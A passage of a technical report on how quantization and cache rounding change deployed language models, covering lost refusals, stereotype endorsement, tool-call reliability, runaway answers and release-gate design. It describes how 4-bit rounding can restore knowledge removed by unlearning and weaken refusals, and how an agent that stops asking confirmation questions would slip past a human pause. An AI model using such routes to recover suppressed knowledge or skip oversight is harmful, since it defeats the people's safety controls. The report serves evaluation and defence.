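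The 2.79-bit Qwen build passed every ordinary check and was classed only as a conditional rise, although a quarter of its articles were echoes rather than continuations. That verdict is borderline, because the rise in endorsements among continued articles was 3.5 points at first but 2.3 when Ferrara regenerated the answers with the same version of llama.cpp as the baseline. A company that sells a writing tool would want to block this build regardless of its effect on stereotypes, and would need a separate assertion that the model continues the article.

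*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), an August article, stated that the safety checks keep passing and that compressed models volunteer stereotypes in roughly one in four open-ended answers. In the current version of the paper, which uses judge labels from November, the checks do flag the worst builds. The one-in-four figure also does not measure the effect of compression, since full-precision Qwen endorsed a stereotype in 29.5% of its answers to requests for advice, stories and posts, compared with 31.9% for the 2.79-bit build. The article did acknowledge that a steady increase in bias with compression was the less certain claim.

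### Refusals lost to cache rounding

A model can also lose refusals when its weights are untouched. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the key-value cache, in 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They counted the share of the original refusals that disappeared:

> refusals lost = prompts refused with the 16-bit cache but answered with the smaller one ÷ prompts refused with the 16-bit cache

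This measure does not count new refusals. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be 5.7% of confirmations lost (52 of 912), although the net change was only −2.8 points.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on a set of 520 harmful requests, while its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, the version of the study listed at ICML 2026, gives the same result in its abstract.

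Mistral is the clearest case of a loss that perplexity failed to reveal. Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at four bits, but its perplexity had already given an obvious warning by rising 1,803-fold at six bits. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose sharply at three bits, yet only 1.7% of refusals disappeared. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at three bits and 91.8% at two. Perplexity can therefore miss a large loss of refusals or rise sharply when few are lost, and a result at one precision may be a poor guide to the next one down.

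Counting refusals without checking which requests the model refused can also be misleading. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B wrongly refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. It had largely lost the ability to tell harmless requests from unsafe ones, yet its total number of refusals on a mixture of the two could easily have gone up.

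Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to the way numbers in the cache share a scale. The cache stores many numbers, called channels, at each position in the text, and a few channels vary over a much wider range than the rest. If all the channels share one scale, the widest makes the rounding steps too coarse for the narrow ones, as the weight of 7.0 did for its block. If the model's refusals depend on narrow channels, rounding can damage refusals badly while perplexity hardly changes.

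Giving each channel its own scale should help in such cases. Xu and colleagues derive how much of the squared rounding error it would remove:

> share removed = 1 − (average squared range of the refusal channels ÷ squared range of the widest channel)

If the refusal channels have a tenth of the widest channel's range, separate scales remove 1 − 0.01, or 99%, of the rounding error. If they are almost as wide as the widest channel, separate scales remove almost none of it. The formula describes rounding error, and refusals may not follow it exactly. In each model's most sensitive layer, separate scales prevented all of the refusal losses in Gemma 2 9B and about half in Qwen2.5 7B.

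The remedies differ accordingly. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen's cache at 16 bits reduced its loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Mistral, using a separate scale for each group of 64 channels worked better than protecting particular layers, and roughly halved its loss, to 7.3%.

Most of these experiments simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also tested vLLM with its FP8 cache. Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the wide-range variant of FP8 and 7.1% with the finer one, compared with 0.2% for a simulated cache with evenly spaced 8-bit values. Qwen2.5 7B was unusually sensitive, so these figures are not typical, but they show that a launch option alone can weaken a model's refusals.

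### What human readers found

Pattern matchers and judge models labelled nearly all the answers in these studies. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) used five linguists instead. The linguists labelled answers from four versions of Llama 3.1 8B to 1,067 questions, chosen because GPT-4o had rated them as likely to draw a refusal. This gave 4,268 labelled question-answer pairs.

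The linguists judged 7.4% of the full-precision model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit build made with QUIK, a method that leaves the most influential weights unrounded. For a 2-bit build made with another method, QuIP#, they judged 13.5% unsafe, and a further 6.3% were gibberish or repetition. The fourth version was a copy of the model whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed, and 37.0% of its answers were unsafe.

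That fourth version also shows a weakness in multiple-choice safety tests. It no longer refused, yet it and the original both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, which asks a model to pick the right answer to questions about safety. The test measures whether a model can recognise a safe answer, not whether it gives one.

The first version of the study covered two models, and the revised version extends it to 66 quantized variants. No quantization method was consistently best. The table shows why, using the first version's results for the same 1,067 questions, as labelled by a judge model.

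| Method | Bits in the name | Change in safe answers, Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Change in safe answers, Mistral 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 4 | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| QUIK | 4 | +0.2 | −8.4 |
| QuIP# | 4 | −8.6 | −5.3 |
| AQLM | 2 | −4.0 | −6.9 |
| QuIP# | 2 | −8.8 | −14.7 |

QUIK was the safest of the 4-bit methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AQLM at 2 bits did less damage to Llama than QuIP# did at 4 bits.

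### Why do 4-bit builds look dangerous in one study and safe in another?

Kadadekar found refusal losses of up to 68 points in 4-bit builds, while none of the builds that Ferrara tested on the article openings at 4.0 bits or more lost over 1.1 points of rebuttals. Much of this difference seems to come from the quantizer and the software around it. Kadadekar also tested all six models in Q4_K_M, the 4-bit GGUF format. None of those builds was a hidden danger, and the refusal rate measured by the judge moved by at most 2.73 points, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after further checks. Ferrara's builds are also GGUF files, so the two studies' results roughly agree for 4-bit GGUF builds, and the alarming results all come from AWQ and GPTQ.

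This may be partly because Q4_K_M stores closer to five bits per weight than four. But AWQ does not always do this much damage. In Kharinaev and colleagues' tests, an AWQ build of Mistral 7B gave 1.7 points fewer safe answers, while the refusal rate of Kadadekar's build fell by 15.9 points.

Kadadekar's comparisons may also include a change of software. The GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in their own libraries. Judging by the number of rows, two of the six models had no 16-bit baseline, and an 8-bit GGUF file took its place. For those models, at least, the AWQ and GPTQ builds differed from the baseline in software as well as rounding. If the programs formatted the prompts differently, that alone could change the style of the answers and the number of refusals. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 1B have suspiciously similar BERTScore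 gains, 8.27 and 8.49 points, which would make sense if something other than rounding had changed in both. Running the 16-bit model in the same software as those builds would show whether the software affected the results.

Model size probably matters as well. Among Kadadekar's hidden-danger AWQ and GPTQ builds, the losses shrink as the models grow, from 62–68 points at one billion parameters to 55 at 2.7 billion (Phi-2), 21–23 at three billion and 12–16 at seven billion. Ferrara's models have 27 billion or more. In the cache study, Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals at four bits, while Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of them. Larger models can still lose refusals, though, as Mixtral, with 46.7 billion parameters, lost 10.2%.

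The choice of prompts matters more than the choice of behaviour. Refusal held up better than rebuttal in Ferrara's Qwen models, where the 2.79-bit build still refused 98.4% of harmful requests, so the difference between the two behaviours cannot account for Kadadekar's larger losses. Kharinaev and colleagues' AWQ build of Llama gave 3.6 points fewer safe answers than the original on questions they had selected as likely to draw a refusal, but only 0.6 points fewer on an older, easier set, which probably contained fewer near-ties.

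The detector inflates some of the losses. Kadadekar's headline refusal figures appear to come from a pattern matcher. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which documents the same runs, defines the refusal rate by a set of about 15 text patterns and reports the judge's count separately. In Kadadekar's screen, refusals in the dangerous builds begin in more varied ways, so a fixed set of patterns will miss more of them. Some refusals that seem to have disappeared may just be worded differently. By the judge's count, the largest change was 51 points for any GPTQ build, compared with 68 by the pattern count, and 8.18 points for any Q3_K_S build. The Llama 3.2 1B build in Q3_K_S therefore meets the 10-point rule only by the pattern count. Still, losses above 50 points are far too large for the detector alone to explain.

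The studies also use different sampling settings. Xu and colleagues always took the top-scoring token, while Ferrara sampled answers from the model's probabilities. Prasad and Pal (2026) point out in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that safety evaluations usually treat such settings as fixed details, although operators change them at deployment.

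None of these studies varies the quantizer and the model's size while holding the prompts, detector and software constant. A useful next experiment would run AWQ and GPTQ builds of a 27-billion-parameter model, along with the 16-bit original, on Kadadekar's prompts in the same software. Until someone does that, a 4-bit result for one model and quantizer is a poor basis for releasing or rejecting a 4-bit build of another.

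## What does counting show for tool calls, output format and runaway answers?

Tool calls are easier to count than refusals or corrected stereotypes, which have to be identified by interpreting free text, so detectors can disagree about them. A tool call is a structured request from the model for the surrounding software to do something, such as run a search. One field in the server's response shows whether the model ended its turn with a tool call. A program can also check the call against its schema, which declares the available tools and the arguments each one takes. Empty answers and answers that hit a length limit are just as easy to detect.

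Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* applies this kind of counting to commercial services. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies serve the models to customers. It built the verifier after users complained about unreliable tool calls. The verifier sends the same 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. Half of the requests are public. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page reproduces one in which the model could search the web or fetch a page, and Moonshot's service answered without doing either.

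The verifier compares whole deployments. A vendor may have quantized the weights further, used different serving software, formatted the prompt differently or parsed the model's output differently. Moonshot's results tables don't list precision, so a bad score in them is not evidence against any particular quantization.

### Agreement on when to call a tool

Suppose that, of 2,000 requests, the reference service calls a tool on 1,150 and a vendor on 1,120, with 1,050 requests in common.

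| | Vendor calls a tool | Vendor does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference calls a tool | 1,050 | 100 | 1,150 |
| Reference does not | 70 | 780 | 850 |
| Total | 1,120 | 880 | 2,000 |

The vendor missed 100 of the reference's calls and made 70 that the reference did not make, so 170 decisions changed even though their total calls differ by only 30.

Moonshot's main measure, F1, combines two shares. The vendor made 91.3% of the reference's calls (1,050 of 1,150), and 93.8% of the vendor's own calls were on requests where the reference also made one (1,050 of 1,120). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

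> F1 = 2 × calls in common ÷ (reference calls + vendor calls)

Here that is 2,100 ÷ 2,270, or 0.925. Churn follows from F1 and the two totals:

> churn = (reference calls + vendor calls) × (1 − F1) ÷ requests

In the example it is 8.5%. An F1 of 0.925 means little, though, without knowing how closely repeated runs of the reference agree. Moonshot AI ran its own service several times to measure this. For the model K2 0905, F1 between runs averaged 84%. If each run made about 1,274 calls, as the published one did, about 408 of the 4,000 decisions differed from one run to the next. For K2 Thinking, which Moonshot ran with more random sampling, F1 averaged 76%, and by the same calculation nearly a quarter of the decisions differed. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 80% for K2 0905 and 73% for K2 Thinking.

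The next table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025. For vendors that passed, Moonshot reported only that they had reached the mark.

| Model | Service | Requests with a tool call | F1 | Calls that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 0905 | Moonshot (reference) | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Fireworks | 1,453 | 80% or more | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 71.96% |
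| K2 0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot (reference) | 1,958 | – | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.10% | 83.05% |

Together called a tool almost exactly as often as the official service and passed on F1, but 28% of its calls broke the schema. Groq's calls were all valid, but it made a different decision from the reference on about 706 requests, according to the churn formula. Checking only the total or only the schema would have missed one of these problems.

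F1 leaves out requests on which neither service calls a tool, so it penalizes a service too little for calling tools too often. Chutes called a tool on 91% of requests, against 49% for the official service, and still came within five points of passing. A service that called a tool on every request would score 66%.

Comparing with a single stored run also hides changes on requests where the model calls a tool on some attempts but not others. If the official service calls a tool on half of its attempts at a request, a vendor's answer will differ from the stored one half the time on average, whether that vendor always calls, never calls or calls at random. Running both services several times on each request would reveal the difference.

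F1 compares only whether each service called a tool, so a search for the wrong thing counts as agreement if the reference also called any tool. EvalScope's copy of the data keeps the official calls in full so that later metrics can compare their contents.

### A failing count that precision did not cause

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's first attempt to run K2 0905 on vLLM and pass Moonshot's test. The model produced 218 valid tool calls, when the official service had produced 1,286. A team that got this result from a new 4-bit build could easily have blamed the four bits. The developer instead found three faults in the way vLLM and the model exchanged text.

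- The prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM ignores template settings that a model's tokenizer does not explicitly declare, and Kimi's tokenizer had not declared the setting that adds this marker. The model carried on the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Kimi's template then printed the list's code into the prompt.
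- vLLM expected each call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", often because it had seen similar identifiers earlier in the conversation, vLLM threw away the whole call.

The developer isolated the missing marker by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level interface, which removed most of the failures. After Moonshot corrected the template, the model called a tool on 1,325 requests, and 1,007 of the calls were valid. F1 was 83.57%, about the same as when the official service was compared with itself, and none of the fixes changed the weights.

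Some of the 318 calls that were still invalid named tools the current request did not offer. The official service prevents this with constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit the declared tools. vLLM had no such component at the time. That probably explains why six deployments in Moonshot's K2 0905 results, including plain vLLM, have 72 to 76% valid calls while most others are at or near 100%.

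Moonshot advises vendors to add constrained decoding, which benefits users. But it makes schema errors a poor sign of damage from quantization, because the server forces a call into the right format even if the model would have got it wrong. A team that uses constrained decoding has to count errors the constraint cannot repair, such as calls to the wrong tool.

The same weights can score very differently depending on who hosts them. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces scores for one DeepSeek model that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies, published in September 2026. On a tool-calling benchmark, DeepSeek's own service scored 81.3%, most other hosts scored five to seven points lower, and the lowest scored 58.4%. One host scored 70.8% on science questions, compared with DeepSeek's 90.2%, but its tool-calling score of 75.2% was in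 line with most other hosts. Each host chooses its own precision and its own software for reading tool calls, so these scores cannot show how much of any gap comes from rounding.

Moonshot has since put the tool-call test into a larger set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the anomalies users reported to wrong sampling settings, so the verifier checks those settings first. It also includes competition maths problems with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, because long answers expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss.

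### Answers that run too long

A quantized model can take longer to reach the right answer, or keep writing until the server cuts it off. collectgarbage's blog post *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* counted both. It tested GLM 5.2, which Z.AI developed and released in FP8, and compared Z.AI's own service with two others that had compressed the model to FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Each service answered 30 hard maths problems three times. An answer counted as a runaway if it reached 65,536 tokens without a usable result.

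Z.AI's service had no runaways and solved 88 of 90. One FP4 service had three runaways and solved 82, and the other had two and solved 85. The difference in runaways could easily be chance. Since Z.AI's service had none, an FP4 service would have needed at least six, or 6.7% of its requests, for a paired test to reach the usual 5% significance level. This is because six coin tosses all land the same way 3.1% of the time, while five do so 6.3% of the time. Even six might not be enough, because the test assumes independent results and three attempts at one problem are not independent.

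The choice of problems also favoured Z.AI. The blog kept only problems that the reference service had solved once, and that service gave runaway answers on 4 of the 45 candidates during this screening. The zero runaway count is therefore partly a result of the selection.

The change in length was easier to detect than the change in runaways, since every answer has a length and very few are runaways. Excluding runaways, the median answer was about 6% longer on one FP4 service and 7% longer on the other, although the interval for the second just reached zero change. A pilot on easier problems found no difference. collectgarbage also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model trained to work in FP4. Its median answer length on two FP4 services was within 3.5% of the length on DeepSeek's own service, which is consistent with no change.

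The median answer length can look normal even when a few runaway answers account for much of the cost. On one of the GLM services, two runaways out of 90 requests accounted for 27% of the total cost. A team therefore needs to count answers that hit the limit as well as measure typical length. It should also count the tokens itself, because the third-party services reported only about 60 to 70% of the reasoning tokens they had returned.

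A detector based on hesitation words would probably have missed these runaways. Some published work describes repeated second-guessing in the output of quantized models, with many uses of "wait" and "but". The GLM runaways contained fewer such words than normal answers, 0.40 per thousand tokens against 1.24 on one service. Checking whether a response hits the limit without giving an answer is simpler and more reliable.

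Output length increased much more in a 2-bit build. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał ran coding tasks in August 2026 in which the model works on a computer over many turns. On tasks that both the 2-bit and 16-bit builds solved, the 2-bit build took about as many turns but wrote about a quarter more tokens. The 1-bit builds scored around the level of guessing on hard science questions. They did worse when set to reason for longer, because they more often used up their token budget and returned an empty answer. According to its maker, the smallest build still had the same top-scoring token as the original about 72% of the time.

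An assertion on length also needs a lower limit, because a cap would never have flagged the echoes from Ferrara's 2.79-bit Qwen build.

### Files that do not work

Some quantized files fail at nearly everything, and simple counts catch only some of them. *Broken on Arrival* tested all 305 builds that met its criteria from 15 families of code-capable models in Ollama's official library. Each build first got 15 easy programming tasks, and the suspicious ones then got all 164 tasks of a larger benchmark. Seven builds solved at most six of the 164, and all seven were labelled as 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with no more than four billion parameters.

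The study also recorded how often answers hit the length limit and how much they repeated themselves. Its repetition score is

> repetition = 6 × occurrences of the most frequent six-word sequence ÷ total words

so a 120-word answer that contains the same six words ten times scores 0.5. A rule that flagged a build if at least 30% of its answers hit the limit, or if its average repetition was at least 0.3, caught four of the seven. It also flagged six other builds, four of which were nearly useless for a different reason.

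The three it missed did not ramble. One, a 3-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, answered a request for a one-line function with a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but no code. Trying to run the answer as code exposed this immediately. Perplexity was also a clear warning sign in all five broken builds for which the study measured it, at 27 to 5,700 times the original model's value.

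The files were not corrupted. *Broken on Arrival* rebuilt five of them from the original weights, without calibration data, and got exactly the same stored weights. Adding calibration data, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, raised the number of tasks the 2-bit Qwen build solved from 0 of 164 to 106 or 113, depending on the calibration text. The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still worked when built with the uncalibrated recipe.

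The wrong prompt format can cause runaway answers as well as failed tool calls. Two community builds of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model came without a chat template, so Ollama used a generic one. The builds hit the length limit on 87% and 96% of the 164 tasks and solved 16 and 18. With the correct template, the same files solved 98 and 101.

The 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds of generation per build and works well for finding near-total failures. None of 66 sampled builds that passed it was non-functional. It is much less sensitive to partial damage because it uses only tasks that every healthy build in the tuning set had solved. The 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B passed 13 of the 15 but solved only 10 of 49 other tasks, compared with 28 for a 4-bit build of the same model.

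### Tests that found little or no change

Several tests of 4-bit builds found no clear loss, but some were too small to detect anything but a large loss. In Migdał's tests, a Q4_K_M build of Qwen3.8 27B matched the 16-bit model on the coding tasks. Results on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, did not visibly change even at 2 bits.

The coding benchmark has 89 tasks. With a single run of each build, a paired test would have needed a net loss of at least six tasks, or 6.7 points, to reach significance. If 18 tasks had changed result, at least 14 would have had to be losses, for a net loss of ten tasks, or 11 points. Migdał's result is good evidence against a collapse at four bits, but a loss of five points could have gone unnoticed. The result also applies only to the files Migdał tested, most of which their maker replaced on 19 August.

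In *Quantize with Confidence?*, Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026) tested six 4-bit methods on two coding models of about seven billion parameters, using five sets of programming tasks in Python and Java. Only five of the 60 comparisons with full precision showed a significant change in the number of tasks solved. Four were losses, three of them with QuIP#, and one was a gain.

The two smallest sets had 42 and 53 tasks. Under an exact paired test corrected for comparing six methods, the smallest significant drop would have been eight tasks lost and none gained, or 19 percentage points on the smaller set and 15 on the larger. On the 53 Java tasks, one method raised the Qwen model's pass rate from 45% to 60% and another lowered it to 32%, but neither change was significant. These results therefore do not show that quantization left the model's ability intact.

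The largest set, BigCodeBench, had 1,140 tasks, enough to detect a net change of about three points if about 15% of results changed, as the published figures roughly imply. Four of the five significant changes came from this set. Afrin and colleagues suggest that damage is easier to detect when tasks are more complex. But BigCodeBench also has 6 to 27 times as many tasks as the other sets, which alone could explain the pattern.

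They also counted features of the code itself, and some of these changed much more than the pass rates. On one set of 190 Python tasks, the full-precision Qwen model wrote 988 lines of code, while its six quantized versions wrote between 1,367 and 1,618. The quantized versions had pass rates of 23% to 31%, none significantly different from the original's 27%. A release gate based on line counts would have blocked all six. It is less clear that quantization caused the increase, because the other model's quantized versions mostly wrote less code than the original on the same tasks. Six methods that round weights in quite different ways are unlikely to lengthen code so consistently, so the full-precision run may be the unusual one.

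## How should a team choose which behaviours to count?

A model has far more behaviours than a team can count, so the team should work from a short ranked list. Each assertion needs its own prompts, detector and margin, and adds a chance of a false alarm. If a build with no real change has a 5% chance of failing any one assertion, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one of five independent assertions, and a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty.

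The candidates are behaviours that users or the surrounding safeguards rely on. Support tickets, the product's documentation and the coding agent's standing instructions show what users expect. The behaviours that safeguards rely on are easier to overlook. For example, the company's software might pause a task whenever the agent asks a question, so that a person can step in. If the agent stops asking questions after quantization, the software never pauses, and nothing in the logs looks wrong.

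Four things decide a candidate's rank:

- Harm: what one failure costs, and who bears the cost.
- Fragility: whether there is a specific reason to expect quantization to disturb this behaviour.
- Frequency: how often real tasks call for it.
- Detectability: whether a detector can recognise it reliably.

The first three combine into a rough estimate:

> expected harm = occasions × plausible change in the rate × harm per failure

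The formula accounts for fragility through the plausible change. Detectability works better as a filter than as a factor in the formula, because a serious behaviour is no less serious when it is hard to detect. If no detector is good enough yet, people can read a sample of answers until one is. Rarity lowers a behaviour's expected harm but doesn't make it harder to test, because the team can write prompts that all call for it.

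### From a requirement to a test

"The agent should be careful with destructive commands" is a requirement, but nobody can count it. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for an earlier generation of language software, gave teams a systematic way to break such statements down. The team lists the abilities a model needs and writes up to three types of test for each. For the coding agent they might be:

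1. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known right answer. The task requires wiping a disk, so the agent must ask.
2. An invariance test changes something irrelevant. Renaming the disk or adding a typo to the request should make no difference to whether the agent asks.
3. A directional test changes something relevant. Adding "there is no backup" should make the agent more likely to ask, never less.

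CheckList tests one model at a time, but a release gate has to compare two, so Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, adapted the approach to successive versions of text classifiers, which assign labels such as "positive" or "negative". Their tool makes and saves altered copies of labelled examples so that it can test every version on the same inputs. Each alteration has a rule, such as "extra spaces must not change the label". The tool compares how often the old and new versions satisfy each rule, and blocks the release if the rate has dropped too far on a rule that the team has marked as serious.

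In a pilot, Hossain and colleagues retrained a small classifier, then distilled it, then quantized it to 8 bits, and made 81 comparisons. The tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Only one of the 16 came from quantization. The clearest came from retraining, which raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 73%, while the share of examples whose label stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

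Quantization raised only one flag in the pilot, which is weak evidence that it is safe. The pilot used 8-bit versions of small classifiers, which choose a label rather than write text. It also compared the quantized version with the distilled one, so it measured only the damage from quantization beyond any caused by distillation. The pilot does suggest that a team with assertions in place should run them on every update.

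Alteron counts only examples that both versions label correctly before any alteration. That filter makes sense for invariance tests, but the basic count in the coding agent's gate has to include every prompt. Filtering confirmations this way would discard the 52 tasks on which only the full-precision build asked for confirmation, which are the losses the company most wants to find.

### Does quantization undo late training?

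Developers usually use the last stages of training, which change the weights only slightly, to teach a model to ask for confirmation, refuse or adopt a style. A common argument is that rounding wipes out such small changes. If late training moves a weight from 0.234 to 0.238 and the rounding step is 0.1, both values round to 0.2, so the quantized model stores the same number it would have stored without the late training.

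Other weights behave differently. One that moves from 0.248 to 0.252 crosses the boundary at 0.25, and its stored value jumps from 0.2 to 0.3. Training changed it by 0.004 and the quantized model changes it by 0.1, or 25 times as much. If the weights lie evenly between boundaries, then

> share of weights that cross a boundary = change ÷ step = 0.004 ÷ 0.1 = 4%
>
> average change after rounding = 4% × 0.1 = 0.004

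On average, rounding preserves the change but makes it much noisier. Most weights lose the change and a few overshoot it. For a single weight, the noise is about 0.02, five times the change itself. Across 25 weights, the changes add up to 0.1, give or take 0.1, so the effect could easily disappear. Across 10,000 weights that all push the same way, they add up to 40, give or take 2, and rounding hardly matters. If the weights lie evenly between boundaries and round independently of each other, there is no general reason to expect rounding to erase the effects of late training.

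### The evidence from unlearning

Research on unlearning can test whether rounding undoes changes made late in training. Unlearning is late training that suppresses particular knowledge, such as the text of copyrighted books, without retraining the model from scratch. If rounding undoes this training, the suppressed knowledge should come back.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that quantization can restore knowledge a model was trained to forget. Models trained with unlearning methods that also try to protect other knowledge kept on average 21% of what they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table shows one such method, applied to a set of BBC news articles. Recall measures how closely the model reproduces the articles it should forget, and the last two columns measure its knowledge of articles it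 should keep.

| Model | Recall, full precision | Recall, 4-bit | Kept knowledge, full precision | Kept knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| After unlearning | 14.1 | 33.8 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

At four bits, the unlearned model scored nearly the same as the original on both measures. The retrained model, which never saw the articles, gained no recall, so quantization must have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights. At eight bits, recall after unlearning was 15.3, about the same as at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as plain rounding. The score for kept knowledge doubled as the unlearning failed, so a team that tracked only usefulness would have seen the 4-bit build as an improvement.

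Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how little unlearning changes the weights, since unlearning methods use very small training steps to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured these changes in a model with seven billion weights. The weights moved by 0.00003 on average, compared with a 4-bit step of 0.268, and 99.94% of them had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

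That figure is less conclusive than it looks, because the remaining 0.06% is about four million weights, each of which moved by at least a whole step. The measurement also used one scale for a whole set of weights. With block scales, as in most 4-bit formats, the steps would be smaller and more weights would cross a boundary. Recall is better evidence that the behaviour reverted. It rose from 0 to 24.4 at four bits, compared with 36.2 for the quantized original. Mishra and Mehreen also proposed a training method to prevent the reversion, but 4-bit models trained with it scored between 24 and 37 on the news articles, no better than without it.

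Other methods have had more success, mostly by making larger changes in fewer places. Zhang and colleagues used larger training steps and changed only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. For one method, this cut 4-bit recall of the Harry Potter books from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, with much larger steps and merged them into the model before rounding. In one test on the books, a measure of privacy leakage at four bits improved from −25.7 to −5.9, where zero is the score of a model that never saw the text. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) concentrated the changes in layers that strongly affect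 the unwanted knowledge but weakly affect other knowledge. They report better forgetting than rival methods at four and eight bits.

Quantization did not completely reverse two further unlearning methods. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised recall of the news articles from 1.1 to 5.8, compared with 46.4 for the quantized original model, and left recall of the books below 1. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at either eight or four bits, though general ability fell somewhat at four bits.

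*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) contains the result that is hardest to reconcile with the simple argument. Its main finding is that 4-bit rounding restores forgotten knowledge, with accuracy on forgotten questions rising from 2.8% to 26.2% for one method. That experiment simulated the rounding of adapters. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapters into the model and used a real 4-bit quantizer, accuracy for the same method fell from 7.0% to 1.4%, while a real 8-bit quantizer raised it to 11.0%. This reverses the expected pattern, in which fewer bits undo more of the forgetting.

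The 8-bit simulation also looks faulty. It gave 0% accuracy for every method, including several that had failed to make the model forget and had scored around 60% at full precision. Harmless rounding would have left those scores near 60%. The results from real quantizers are more reliable, and they show that even the direction of the effect can depend on the format.

### A trained-in style

Most late training adds a behaviour, unlike unlearning, which removes something. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by training DeepSeek-V3 on a small set of conversations in a distinctive style. They then rounded the model to FP8 and scored style and general ability from 0 to 2.

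| Build | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the style training | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| After it, 16-bit | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| After it, FP8 with a scale per block | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| After it, FP8 with a scale per channel | 1.323 | 1.501 |

Quantizing to block-scaled FP8 removed 42% of the style that training had added, while general ability rose slightly. The loss is surprisingly large for FP8, which usually has almost no effect on benchmark scores.

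The starting point probably explains much of it. DeepSeek released V3 in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted it to 16 bits before training, so the original weights already sat on FP8 values, as if every weight in the earlier example started at exactly 0.2 or 0.3. If the new rounding grid lines up with the old one, a change of 0.004 never reaches a boundary and disappears. Block scaling, which the official file also uses, did lose more style than channel scaling. When the researchers chose scales to minimize rounding error, style fell as low as 0.260, almost back to where it had started. Choosing scales that preserved the direction of the changes restored it to 1.718.

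The experiment covers one model and a toy dataset, but the situation is common, because developers now release many models in FP8 or FP4 and companies fine-tune them. These companies have good reason to put the behaviours they added high on the list.

The fact that a behaviour was learned late in training is a reason to test it, but doesn't reliably predict whether it will survive quantization. Refusing and correcting stereotypes are also largely products of late training, and both survived in most of the 4-bit GGUF builds described earlier. A team can improve its prediction with little effort by running the candidate prompts through the model as it was before the last stage of training. If that model already asked for confirmation on 85% of tasks and the finished one asks on 91%, reverting to the earlier behaviour would lower the rate by only six points. If the earlier model asked on 10%,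 reverting would lower it by 81 points.

### Close decisions, long outputs and other languages

Near-ties change most easily, and a team can find them without quantizing anything by running the full-precision build ten times on each prompt at its normal sampling settings. A task is probably safe if the agent asks all ten times, but it is a near-tie if the agent asks only six times. A behaviour with many near-ties belongs higher on the list. The same runs also show which real situations are ambiguous, such as deleting a folder that may be temporary.

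Rounding is more likely to change a long output than a short one. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing at least one change, and an answer of 2,000 tokens has about an 86% chance. Most such changes are harmless rewordings. The behaviours at risk depend on the whole sequence of steps, so a team that tests only the first reply will miss failures such as a model that, after fifty tool calls, no longer obeys an instruction from the start of the session.

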